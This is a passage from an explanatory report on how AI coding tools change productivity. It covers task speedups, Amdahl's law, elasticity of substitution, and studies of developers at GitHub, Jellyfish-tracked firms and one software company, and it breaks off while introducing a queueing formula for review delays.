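The models agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, but much less on how long they would take. On a typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. For example, the three models might put the same change at 16, 24 and 40 hours. Whether a day passes the 24-hour mark depends a lot on which model is right. The trend in the estimates is more reliable than their level, because the same models produced them every quarter. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference in a test on 20 pull requests, but Epoch had no human estimates to compare the results with. METR's comparison doesn't apply here, because its model read whole transcripts.

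Epoch calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would not have written the same code. Suppose an agent writes a feature and 50 tests that would take a person 30 hours to write. An engineer working by hand might write the feature and ten tests in 12 hours, or decide the feature wasn't worth the effort. In either case, the engineer with AI has not saved 30 hours. A change that would take longer to write is also not necessarily more valuable.

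### Lines of code and pull requests

Lines of code are the easiest measure to collect because the software that stores a company's code records them automatically. A company calculates productivity by dividing the number of lines merged in a period by the number of people who wrote them, but comparing this figure with one from an earlier period usually overstates the gain.

Code written with AI tends to use more lines for the same purpose. Kwa (2026) looked at ten developers in METR's first trial who completed tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. This range is wide and comes from early 2025 models, so it is only a rough guide to current ones. Kwa calculates that adjusting for the extra lines, with 1.83 as a central estimate, would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code to a 4.4-fold increase.

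Some lines of code are also harder to write than others. Epoch tells its models that a person can rename something across 500 lines quickly, while a 60-line change to code in which several processes run at once can take a day. METR compared one staff member's daily lines of code with GPT-5's estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand, and the number of lines explained only 46% of the variation in the estimates.

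A line count also gives code that is only slightly useful the same weight as code that a project can't do without. Kwa reports that METR staff now produce a lot of code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. One person redid a project's entire statistical analysis just to check that a result made sense.

The average also depends on how many people are counted. Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so if salespeople start making small changes with AI, the average falls even when the engineers produce as much as before. It rises if occasional contributors stop, though Kwa thinks a large drop in their number is possible but unlikely at Anthropic.

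Counting pull requests avoids the problem of wordy code, but a developer can submit one change as a single pull request or split it into ten. Splitting can be good practice, since small changes are easier to review, but it raises the count without adding any work.

Kwa argues that code output is still useful if researchers correct for these faults. How much code people write depends on how they divide their time, which reflects how much they think more code is worth. A speedup on coding tasks alone doesn't show this. But the reasoning holds only if people choose their tasks sensibly, and Kwa notes that AI has also made writing code more fun, so people may write more for that reason.

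### Estimates from autumn 2026

OpenAI has begun to estimate how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. People still had to step in on more than half of the tasks in each group, which limits how many agents one person can direct. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The task lengths are estimates of human time, which the transcript studies also rely on.

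METR tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

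Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. The figure also describes the pace of the company's research, which depends on staff numbers and computing power as well as each employee's output, so it does not mean that each researcher does the work of two.

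The newest method randomly assigns people to different AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training an AI model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8. But the pilot covers only one task, which is easy to score, and it measures only what the newer model adds to the older one. The speedup over working without AI would be 1.8 multiplied by the speedup from Opus 4.6, which METR did not measure.

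## From faster tasks to a worker's whole output

Most trials and transcript studies measure speed on the tasks people use AI for, but few jobs consist only of such tasks. The increase in a worker's weekly output also depends on how much of the week those tasks used to take and whether the worker still does the same mix of work.

### If the mix of work stays the same

Take an analyst who works 40 hours a week and spends 32 of them on tasks that AI makes 16 times as fast. The other 8 hours go on meetings and phone calls, which take as long as ever. With AI, the same week's work takes 2 hours plus 8, or 10 in all, so the analyst can do four weeks' work in one. The general formula is:

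**uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Here p is the share of working time that the affected tasks took before AI, and s is their speedup. For the analyst, p is 0.8 and s is 16. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on several of them at once. Some papers on AI and work, such as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), also cite Amdahl.

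If AI speeds up a share p of the job, the uplift can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however fast AI becomes, because the rest of the work still takes its usual time. A fourfold uplift therefore requires AI to speed up more than 75% of the job.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | Uplift if those tasks go 4 times as fast | Highest possible uplift | Speedup needed for a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 | Impossible |
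| 75% | 2.3 | 4 | Out of reach at any speed |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5 | 16 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 10 | 6 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 20 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 4 | No limit | 4 |

When AI speeds up only a small share of the work, even a modest speedup captures most of the possible gain. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of an AI that drafts changes 20 times as fast when drafting takes 20% of the time. The whole process becomes 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.25.

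Jobs contain many kinds of task with different speedups. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the formula to cover them by dividing each task's share of time by its own speedup, adding up the results, and dividing 1 by the total. For example, a worker might spend half their time on coding, which AI makes four times as fast, 30% on documents, which go twice as fast, and 20% in meetings, which don't change. The total is 0.125 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.475, which gives an uplift of about 2.1. For a fourfold uplift, the total would have to fall to 0.25, and meetings alone account for 0.2 of that.

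Some of the unchanged work is physical. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector, who can write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each property. As the reports take less time, travel and inspection fill more of the week, and speeding up the reports further saves less time.

Amdahl's law also assumes that one step follows another. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that steps in real work overlap and often have to wait for people. If a draft would have been ready before a fixed review meeting anyway, writing it faster doesn't finish the project any earlier. But it frees the writer for other work, so a worker's output can rise even when the project takes just as long.

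### How much of a programmer's job is coding

Surveys differ widely on how developers spend their time. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in mid-2024. They reported how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over their last five working days. Meetings and other communication took the most time, about 12%, followed by coding at 11% and debugging at 9%. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of their time coding.

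Amazon Web Services says developers report only one hour of coding a day (Lake, 2024, *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding*). ITC.ua (2025) gives a figure from the research firm IDC for application development. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked developers to divide their time among six categories. An even lower figure comes from older research reviewed by Meyer, Barton and colleagues in *The Work Life of Developers*, but it is for time in software process tools, which is not quite the same as coding.

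| Source | What it counts | Share of time | Highest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, citing an earlier study | Using software process tools | 9% | 1.10 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding new features | 11% | 1.12 |
| Lake | "Actual coding", in an eight-hour day | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| ITC.ua | Application development | 16% | 1.19 |
| Sonar | Writing or improving code | 32% | 1.47 |
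| Sonar | The same, plus maintaining, testing and securing it | 67% | 3.0 |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts as coding. Sonar's figure doubles once it includes maintenance, testing and security. But definitions don't explain all of the spread, because coding, debugging, design and code review together come to only about 31% at Microsoft. Only 8% of invited developers completed the Microsoft survey, and it took place during a company-wide security push that may have taken time away from other work.

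Even with the broadest definition of coding, an AI that did all of it instantly would make a programmer only three times as productive. To reach four times, meetings, design work or customer support would also have to get faster. Agents already help with some of this, so the share used in the formula should include all the work that AI speeds up, and it may be larger than any of the figures for coding.

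The formula also needs the share of time a task took before AI. If coding takes half of a 40-hour week and becomes four times as fast, the same work takes 25 hours, with 5 for coding and 20 for everything else. Coding is now only 20% of the total, and using that share in the formula would give an uplift of 1.18 instead of the true 1.6. Many developers already used AI in 2024, so the coding shares in that year's surveys may be slightly lower than the pre-AI share. Those in a survey taken today could be much too low.

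### If people change what they do

Amdahl's law, applied to a worker, assumes that they do the same work as before and finish early. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a more powerful computer usually use it to solve bigger problems. Workers with AI also change what they do, so there can be several answers to how much more productive they are.

A May 2026 note by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR separates three of them:

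- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time that a typical day's work from before AI took then, divided by the time it would take with AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the time that a typical day's work today would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- **Uplift in value** is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before.

Their example is an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on code. Before AI, each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of these two numbers. Doubling both doubles the value, but doubling only one raises it by about 41%, because each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other.

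METR's example uses coding speedups of two and five times. Suppose instead that AI makes coding four times as fast and doesn't affect work on documents. The old day's work now takes 5 hours instead of 8, with 4 hours for the documents and 1 for the code. Uplift on old tasks is therefore 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6, which is also the speedup Amdahl's law gives.

The engineer fills the spare time with more work. The best plan is still to spend four hours on documents and four on coding, which yields 4 documents and 16 code changes. Moving an hour from documents to coding would yield 3 documents and 20 changes, which have a lower value. The 4 documents and 16 changes would have taken 20 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5. The value has risen from 4 to 8, so uplift in value is 2.

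| Speedup on code | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 4 | 8.5 |

For this engineer to produce four times as much value, coding has to become 16 times as fast. The engineer could then accurately report that the day's work would have taken 8.5 times as long without AI, while someone who timed the tasks the engineer did before AI would find that AI made them less than twice as fast overall.

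The measures rank in this order because people choose the mix of work that suits them best. With AI, the engineer in the fourfold case could have kept the old mix and produced 6.4 documents and 6.4 code changes, worth 1.6 times as much as before. The engineer chose a different mix because it was worth more, so uplift in value is higher than uplift on old tasks.

The same reasoning applies to the workday before AI. Without AI, the engineer could have done 40% of today's work in eight hours, which is 1.6 documents and 6.4 code changes, worth 3.2. But the mix the engineer actually chose back then was worth 4. Comparing today's work with a mix the engineer would not have chosen makes work without AI look less productive than it was, so uplift on new tasks is too high.

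*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this for any number of tasks, provided that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. Economists know the result from measuring the cost of living, where prices play the role that task times play here. A price index based on what people used to buy misses what they gain by switching to goods that have become cheaper, and an index based on what they buy now overstates that gain.

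The ranking can fail if people don't choose the most valuable mix. They may misjudge where AI helps, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or spend time on AI now because they expect the practice to help later. Suppose the engineer wrongly thinks that AI mainly speeds up documents, and spends seven hours on them and one on code. The engineer finishes 7 documents and 4 code changes that day, which would have taken 11 hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is then about 1.4, below the 1.6 for old tasks, and uplift in value is only 1.3. The measures also depend on how people divide their work into tasks, and there is no standard way to do that.

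Studies of AI differ in which of these quantities they come closest to measuring. METR's transcript study estimates how long today's work would have taken without AI, so its factors describe new tasks. In METR's survey, the gap between speed and value is in the direction this theory predicts. Trials are harder to classify. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, notes that the developers who chose tasks for METR's first trial mostly weren't using AI, while those in later trials would be. The first trial is therefore closer to measuring old tasks and the second to measuring new ones, so the difference between their results is harder to interpret as a change in how much AI helps.

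### Tasks that people do only because AI made them cheap

The time AI appears to save overstates the value gained most when a task is worth doing only because AI has made it easier. METR staff call these "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham compares AI to a discount that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota without lowering the price of other cars. People who used to buy a Toyota will switch, but they gain less than the full discount because they were never willing to pay the extra for a Cadillac.

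One of the two METR researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Earlier tools had made this easier, but it still wasn't worth the effort. Work that would once have taken months now takes minutes, which can feel like an enormous gain in productivity. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that the value of this gain is modest, because the researcher would probably have built some apps before if they had been worth months of work.

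For tasks like this, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor, because the time the work would have taken by hand has no upper limit and adds nothing to the value of the result. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this partly explains why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity has grown only modestly.

Kwa points out that this work still has some value, because people give up other work to do it. Suppose someone spends an hour with AI on a tool that would have taken 25 hours to write by hand. If they use their time sensibly, the tool is worth at least as much as an hour of their other work. That makes it worth at least 4% of what 25 hours of ordinary work would produce, and perhaps much more.

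### How well one kind of work makes up for another

The square-root rule in METR's example is only one possibility. How much a worker gains from faster coding depends on how useful extra code is when the amount of everything else stays the same. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Kwa compares an elasticity near zero to left and right shoes, where more of one is no use without more of the other, and a very high one to butter and margarine. If the elasticity stays constant and people divide their time in the best way, then:

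**uplift = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))**

The sign ^ means "to the power of". When σ is zero, both powers are −1. Raising a number to the power −1 means dividing 1 by it. The formula then becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s), which is Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law therefore applies when a worker needs every kind of task in fixed proportions.

The formula divides by zero when σ is exactly 1, but the uplift approaches s^p as σ approaches 1. For a worker who spent half their time on code before AI, that is the square root of s, which is METR's example. The table shows the results for the same worker at other elasticities.

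| Elasticity (σ) | Uplift if code is 4 times as fast | Share of time then spent on code | Speedup on code needed for a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 20% | Impossible, as the limit is 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 33% | Out of reach at any speed |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 80% | 7 |
| Infinite | 4 | 100% | 4 |

If the elasticity is infinite, code is a perfect substitute for the worker's other work, so the worker does nothing but code and gains the full speedup. Few real jobs allow this. For example, a programmer who stopped talking to customers and reading colleagues' code would soon be writing the wrong software.

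We can estimate the elasticity, σ, from the third column. If people spend a smaller share of their time on coding after it gets faster, σ is below 1, and if they spend a larger share, it is above 1. An employer who knows the speedup and the shares before and after it can work out the uplift without asking staff how productive they feel, as long as staff divide their time sensibly.

Using only one of the two shares can cause large errors. Cunningham calculates the gain when AI makes 10% of a person's work five times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, output rises by 8.7% if the task took 10% of the person's time before AI, but by 40% if it takes 10% now. In the second case, the task took about 36% of their time before AI, so AI has sped up much more of the job.

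Cunningham's own use of ChatGPT shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that Cunningham spends five minutes a day using it for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand, a speedup of about 100. The day's work would have taken almost 16 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is about 2. But if Cunningham also spent five minutes a day on literature reviews before ChatGPT, σ is 1 and the formula gives an uplift of only about 1.05.

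Nobody has a reliable general value for σ. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that can replace other work, which would put σ above 1. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates it at 0.25, but for substitution between AI-generated code and human review effort, not between the different parts of one person's job. The elasticity may also change as a task gets faster. Cunningham compares this to a method of turning lead into gold. People would replace steel or bronze with gold only after its price had fallen a long way, so their behaviour at today's price is a poor guide to what they would do then. For very large speedups, Cunningham recommends tracing how much of a task people do at each speed instead of assuming one elasticity throughout.

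### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code per person as before AI. This figure reflects both faster coding and any change in the time they spend coding. Kwa used the constant-elasticity formula to infer the uplift of the researchers as a whole from this figure.

Kwa first assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and that AI speeds up only coding. He also assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that they divide their time to make the most progress. If σ is 1, they keep spending half their time on code, and the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

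The result barely changes with the elasticity. At σ = 0.5, people producing eight times as much code would write it about 23 times as fast and cut their coding time from 50% to 17% of their total time. They would spend the time saved on other research, and the uplift would be 2.75. At σ = 2, they would write code only 4.8 times as fast but spend 83% of their time on it, for an uplift of 2.91. The two uplifts are similar partly by coincidence, because eight is close to 7.4, roughly the factor of increase in output at which the effect of σ nearly cancels out. The elasticity can't be zero here, because people who need code and other work in fixed proportions could at most double their code.

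The share of time spent coding matters far more. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding instead of half, the uplift would be 2 (the cube root of 8), and if they spent two thirds, it would be 4. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of the shares people said were reasonable, but has substantial doubts about it. With the 11% from the Microsoft survey, the uplift would be only 1.26, although AI researchers may well spend more time coding than Microsoft's developers do.

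Kwa then drops the assumption that AI speeds up all coding equally. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick script, than with code where a mistake would have serious consequences. In the adjusted version, if AI makes writing low-stakes code 27 times as fast, it makes writing high-stakes code only 3 times as fast. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of the old coding time went to low-stakes code, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

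If some of the extra code is just wordiness, the adjusted uplift is lower still. Kwa's correction for extra lines leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which gives an adjusted uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters. To explain that rise, AI would have had to become much wordier in those six months, but Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones.

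Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives more weight than Kwa does to wordiness and to code that is barely useful or written for fun. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, well below Kwa's figure.

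The estimate could also be too low, because AI helps with other parts of research too. If it makes them 1.3 times as fast, the simple version of the formula gives 3.2 instead of 2.8. To reach the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported, AI would have to double the speed of everything other than coding, on top of the eightfold increase in code. That is possible, but the code count is not evidence that it has happened.

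Kwa's figure of 2.5 means that researchers work 2.5 times as fast at everything. By Redwood Research's reasoning, this is worth more than having 2.5 times as many people, so each researcher could do the work of more than 2.5. But the company's research doesn't speed up by the same factor, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt under which an uplift of 2.8 would make research progress about 1.8 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress.

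### Estimating the gain from 100,000 conversations

In 2025, Anthropic used time savings on single tasks to estimate AI's effect on output across the whole US economy. It had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by 80%, making them five times as fast. The estimated saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports.

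Anthropic matched the conversations to tasks in the O\*NET catalogue. Claude estimated how much of each occupation's time goes on each task, and Anthropic weighted the gains by each occupation's share of total US wages. It counted no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. Anthropic estimated that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for ten years, assuming that every workplace adopts AI by the end of that time and that AI doesn't improve.

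METR restates the calculation as a one-off gain of about 17%. Tasks for which people regularly use Claude make up about 11% of working time, weighted by wages, and multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives roughly that figure. This method assumes an elasticity of 1, whereas Amdahl's law would give a gain of about 10% from the same numbers. Both gains are far smaller than a fourfold uplift, but they are averages over all jobs, including the many that AI barely touches, so they don't rule out much larger gains for some workers.

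Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's estimates leave out the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends, so the 80% is probably too high. The estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers did, with a correlation with the actual times of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' forecasts. But Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

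METR's main objection is that the result would probably be too high even if every time estimate were right, because each O\*NET task covers many different pieces of work. METR therefore doesn't treat it as a lower bound, as uplift on old tasks is, even though the O\*NET shares describe work from before AI. For example, "Prepare invoices, reports, memos, letters" is a single entry. Claude may speed up the memos that people bring to it by a factor of five without doing the same for every invoice and letter, and people tend to bring it the work where it helps most. They may also write memos that they would once have skipped.

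Suppose office workers spent ten hours a week on documents before AI, and AI now lets them do two hours of that work five times as fast. The same documents now take 8.4 hours, so the overall speedup is 1.19 times rather than 5. If the same were true of every kind of task in the study, the gain for the economy would be about 2%, not 17%.

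## From more code to more finished software

Uplift describes only one person's output, while the finished software that customers buy is the work of a whole company. How much of a programmer's extra code ends up in that software depends on the later stages, from review to release.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, follows the gain through these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It covers three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as the version of Codex that runs on remote computers, take an assignment and return a pull request.

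Developers tend to adopt a tool when they are busy, which can make it look more useful than it is. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and who opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because developers who seem to work without AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, it includes only the work the agents submitted themselves.

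| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 |

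These developers' gain in releases was less than a third, though someone counting files could say that each does the work of four.

The last column adds up the three gains, but no group of developers went through all three steps in the study. The autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and the agent figures from developers who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents add nothing to the release figure because they could not issue releases.

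The percentages are also averages across developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A full-time professional's gain is therefore probably smaller than the percentages in the table.

As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Busy periods alone are therefore unlikely to explain a rise of 109%.

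### Weak links

Economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory explains why a large gain at one step can add little to the final product. The theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, assumes that a product's value depends on every step going right. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, about 60% of products work. Perfecting one step raises that to only 63%. Later work on "weak links" applies similar reasoning to quantities, where the scarcest input limits the output of the whole process.

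Demirer, Musolff and Yang build a model of software production on this idea. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking code or deciding which changes belong together. If output at the earlier stage rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, then:

**gain at the next stage = (θ × A^r + 1 − θ)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more work from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how well extra incoming work makes up for a lack of human effort. This is a version of the constant-elasticity formula for a single worker's uplift that doesn't account for people moving their time to the stages that need it.

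The researchers fitted the model to autocomplete, because it helps only with the first stage, writing lines of code. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25, which makes r −3. Applying the formula repeatedly with those values gives the predictions below. The last column shows what would happen if AI could supply unlimited code.

| Stage | Measured factor | Predicted factor | Predicted factor with unlimited code |
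|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | Starting point | No limit |
| Files | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

In this model, a tool that only writes code can raise releases by at most about 9%, however fast it gets. A tool that helps at a later stage can raise them more, because its gain has fewer stages to pass through.

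The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough figure. It comes from two parameters fitted to five results for a tool from 2022, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang call their model highly stylised. It also depends heavily on the large drop from lines to files. If developers accept wordier code than they would have typed, part of that drop reflects longer code rather than a bottleneck, and the true elasticity is higher.

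The model also underestimates the effect of interactive agents, predicting only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. The researchers conclude that agents help directly with those stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit of 9% therefore doesn't apply to agents, and the bottleneck has moved closer to the finished product as the tools have improved.

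### More apps but no more use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also looks at whether more software reached the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though growth began in 2024, before agents were common. New apps on Google Play, the app store for Android phones, had a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

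To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Android and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months also rose, from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang conclude from this that users did not benefit by finding apps that suit them better. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more new apps still reach ten ratings. Some people may well have found an app that suits them better, even though total use did not grow.

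The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give. A software company could improve poor apps with more testing and polishing, but that would not give people more time to use them. The data also cover barely a year of agents, and new apps can take longer than three months to catch on.

### Output and employment at 718 firms

Most commercial software never appears in a public project. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The paper's August 2026 version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

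Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that the comparison is fair because the time a firm takes to test a tool and get it approved by its lawyers and security staff has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

Assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

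Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program in which teams list the fixes and features they plan to make. An issue counts as resolved once the work is in use. The number of resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The number of completed projects showed the same pattern. These counts would miss a gain if AI led teams to put more work into each issue, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average prediction did not change.

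These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, even for lines of code. One reason is that Chen and Stratton measure what happens when a firm adopts AI, so their averages include engineers who hardly use it. The two sets of percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, but in both studies the gain in finished software is smaller than the gain in code.

In the Jellyfish records, code reviews also took longer after firms adopted agents. Reviewers had more code to check, they left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

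Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. Their data on total headcount, taken from LinkedIn profiles, rule out a fall of more than 2.9% due to agents. Their estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so it is compatible with a firm cutting one engineer in ten but not three in four. Even if resolved issues had risen by the full 12% and the number of engineers fallen by the full 13.8%, output per engineer would be only 1.3 times as high (1.12 ÷ 0.862).

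These results cover firms up to March 2026, and employers may take longer than that to adjust staffing. Chen and Stratton released a new version on 14 November with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) argues that the new version supports the view that firms are producing code faster than developers can read it.

### A firm that ordered its developers to double their output

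In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company gave them coding tools with no spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI with other developers at the company in the same month, and attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use. The rest of the rise affected all developers at once in early 2026. It could be due to better AI models or to something unrelated, so the effect of AI is between 1.5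 and 2.09.

The gain was uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26% and light users gained nothing. People may use AI heavily partly because they have a lot to do, so this doesn't show that light users would triple their output by using it more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant.

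He and his colleagues found little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, which a target like this encourages. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features per developer rose slightly more than the number of pull requests. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show how much the extra code was worth to customers, and the study didn't measure releases or sales.

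The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, more than pull requests per developer did, which implies that about 50% more people were writing code. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had written little code before. The number of people reviewing code also rose by 50%, so each reviewer had twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the order | By April 2026 |
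|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. People therefore kept up mostly by reading less closely or by leaving reviews to AI.

There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a common response to a serious mistake, did not rise. However, developers often repair faulty code instead of reversing it, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues had no data on outages or customer complaints.

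### Why faster drafting can make everyone wait longer

Reviewers don't have to be busy all the time for a queue to form. Work arrives unevenly, and a single difficult case can hold up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to show how AI can reduce the average time a task takes and still lengthen the queue. For tasks that arrive at random:

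**average wait = (u ÷ (1 − u)) × ((1 + v) ÷ 2) × average time per task**

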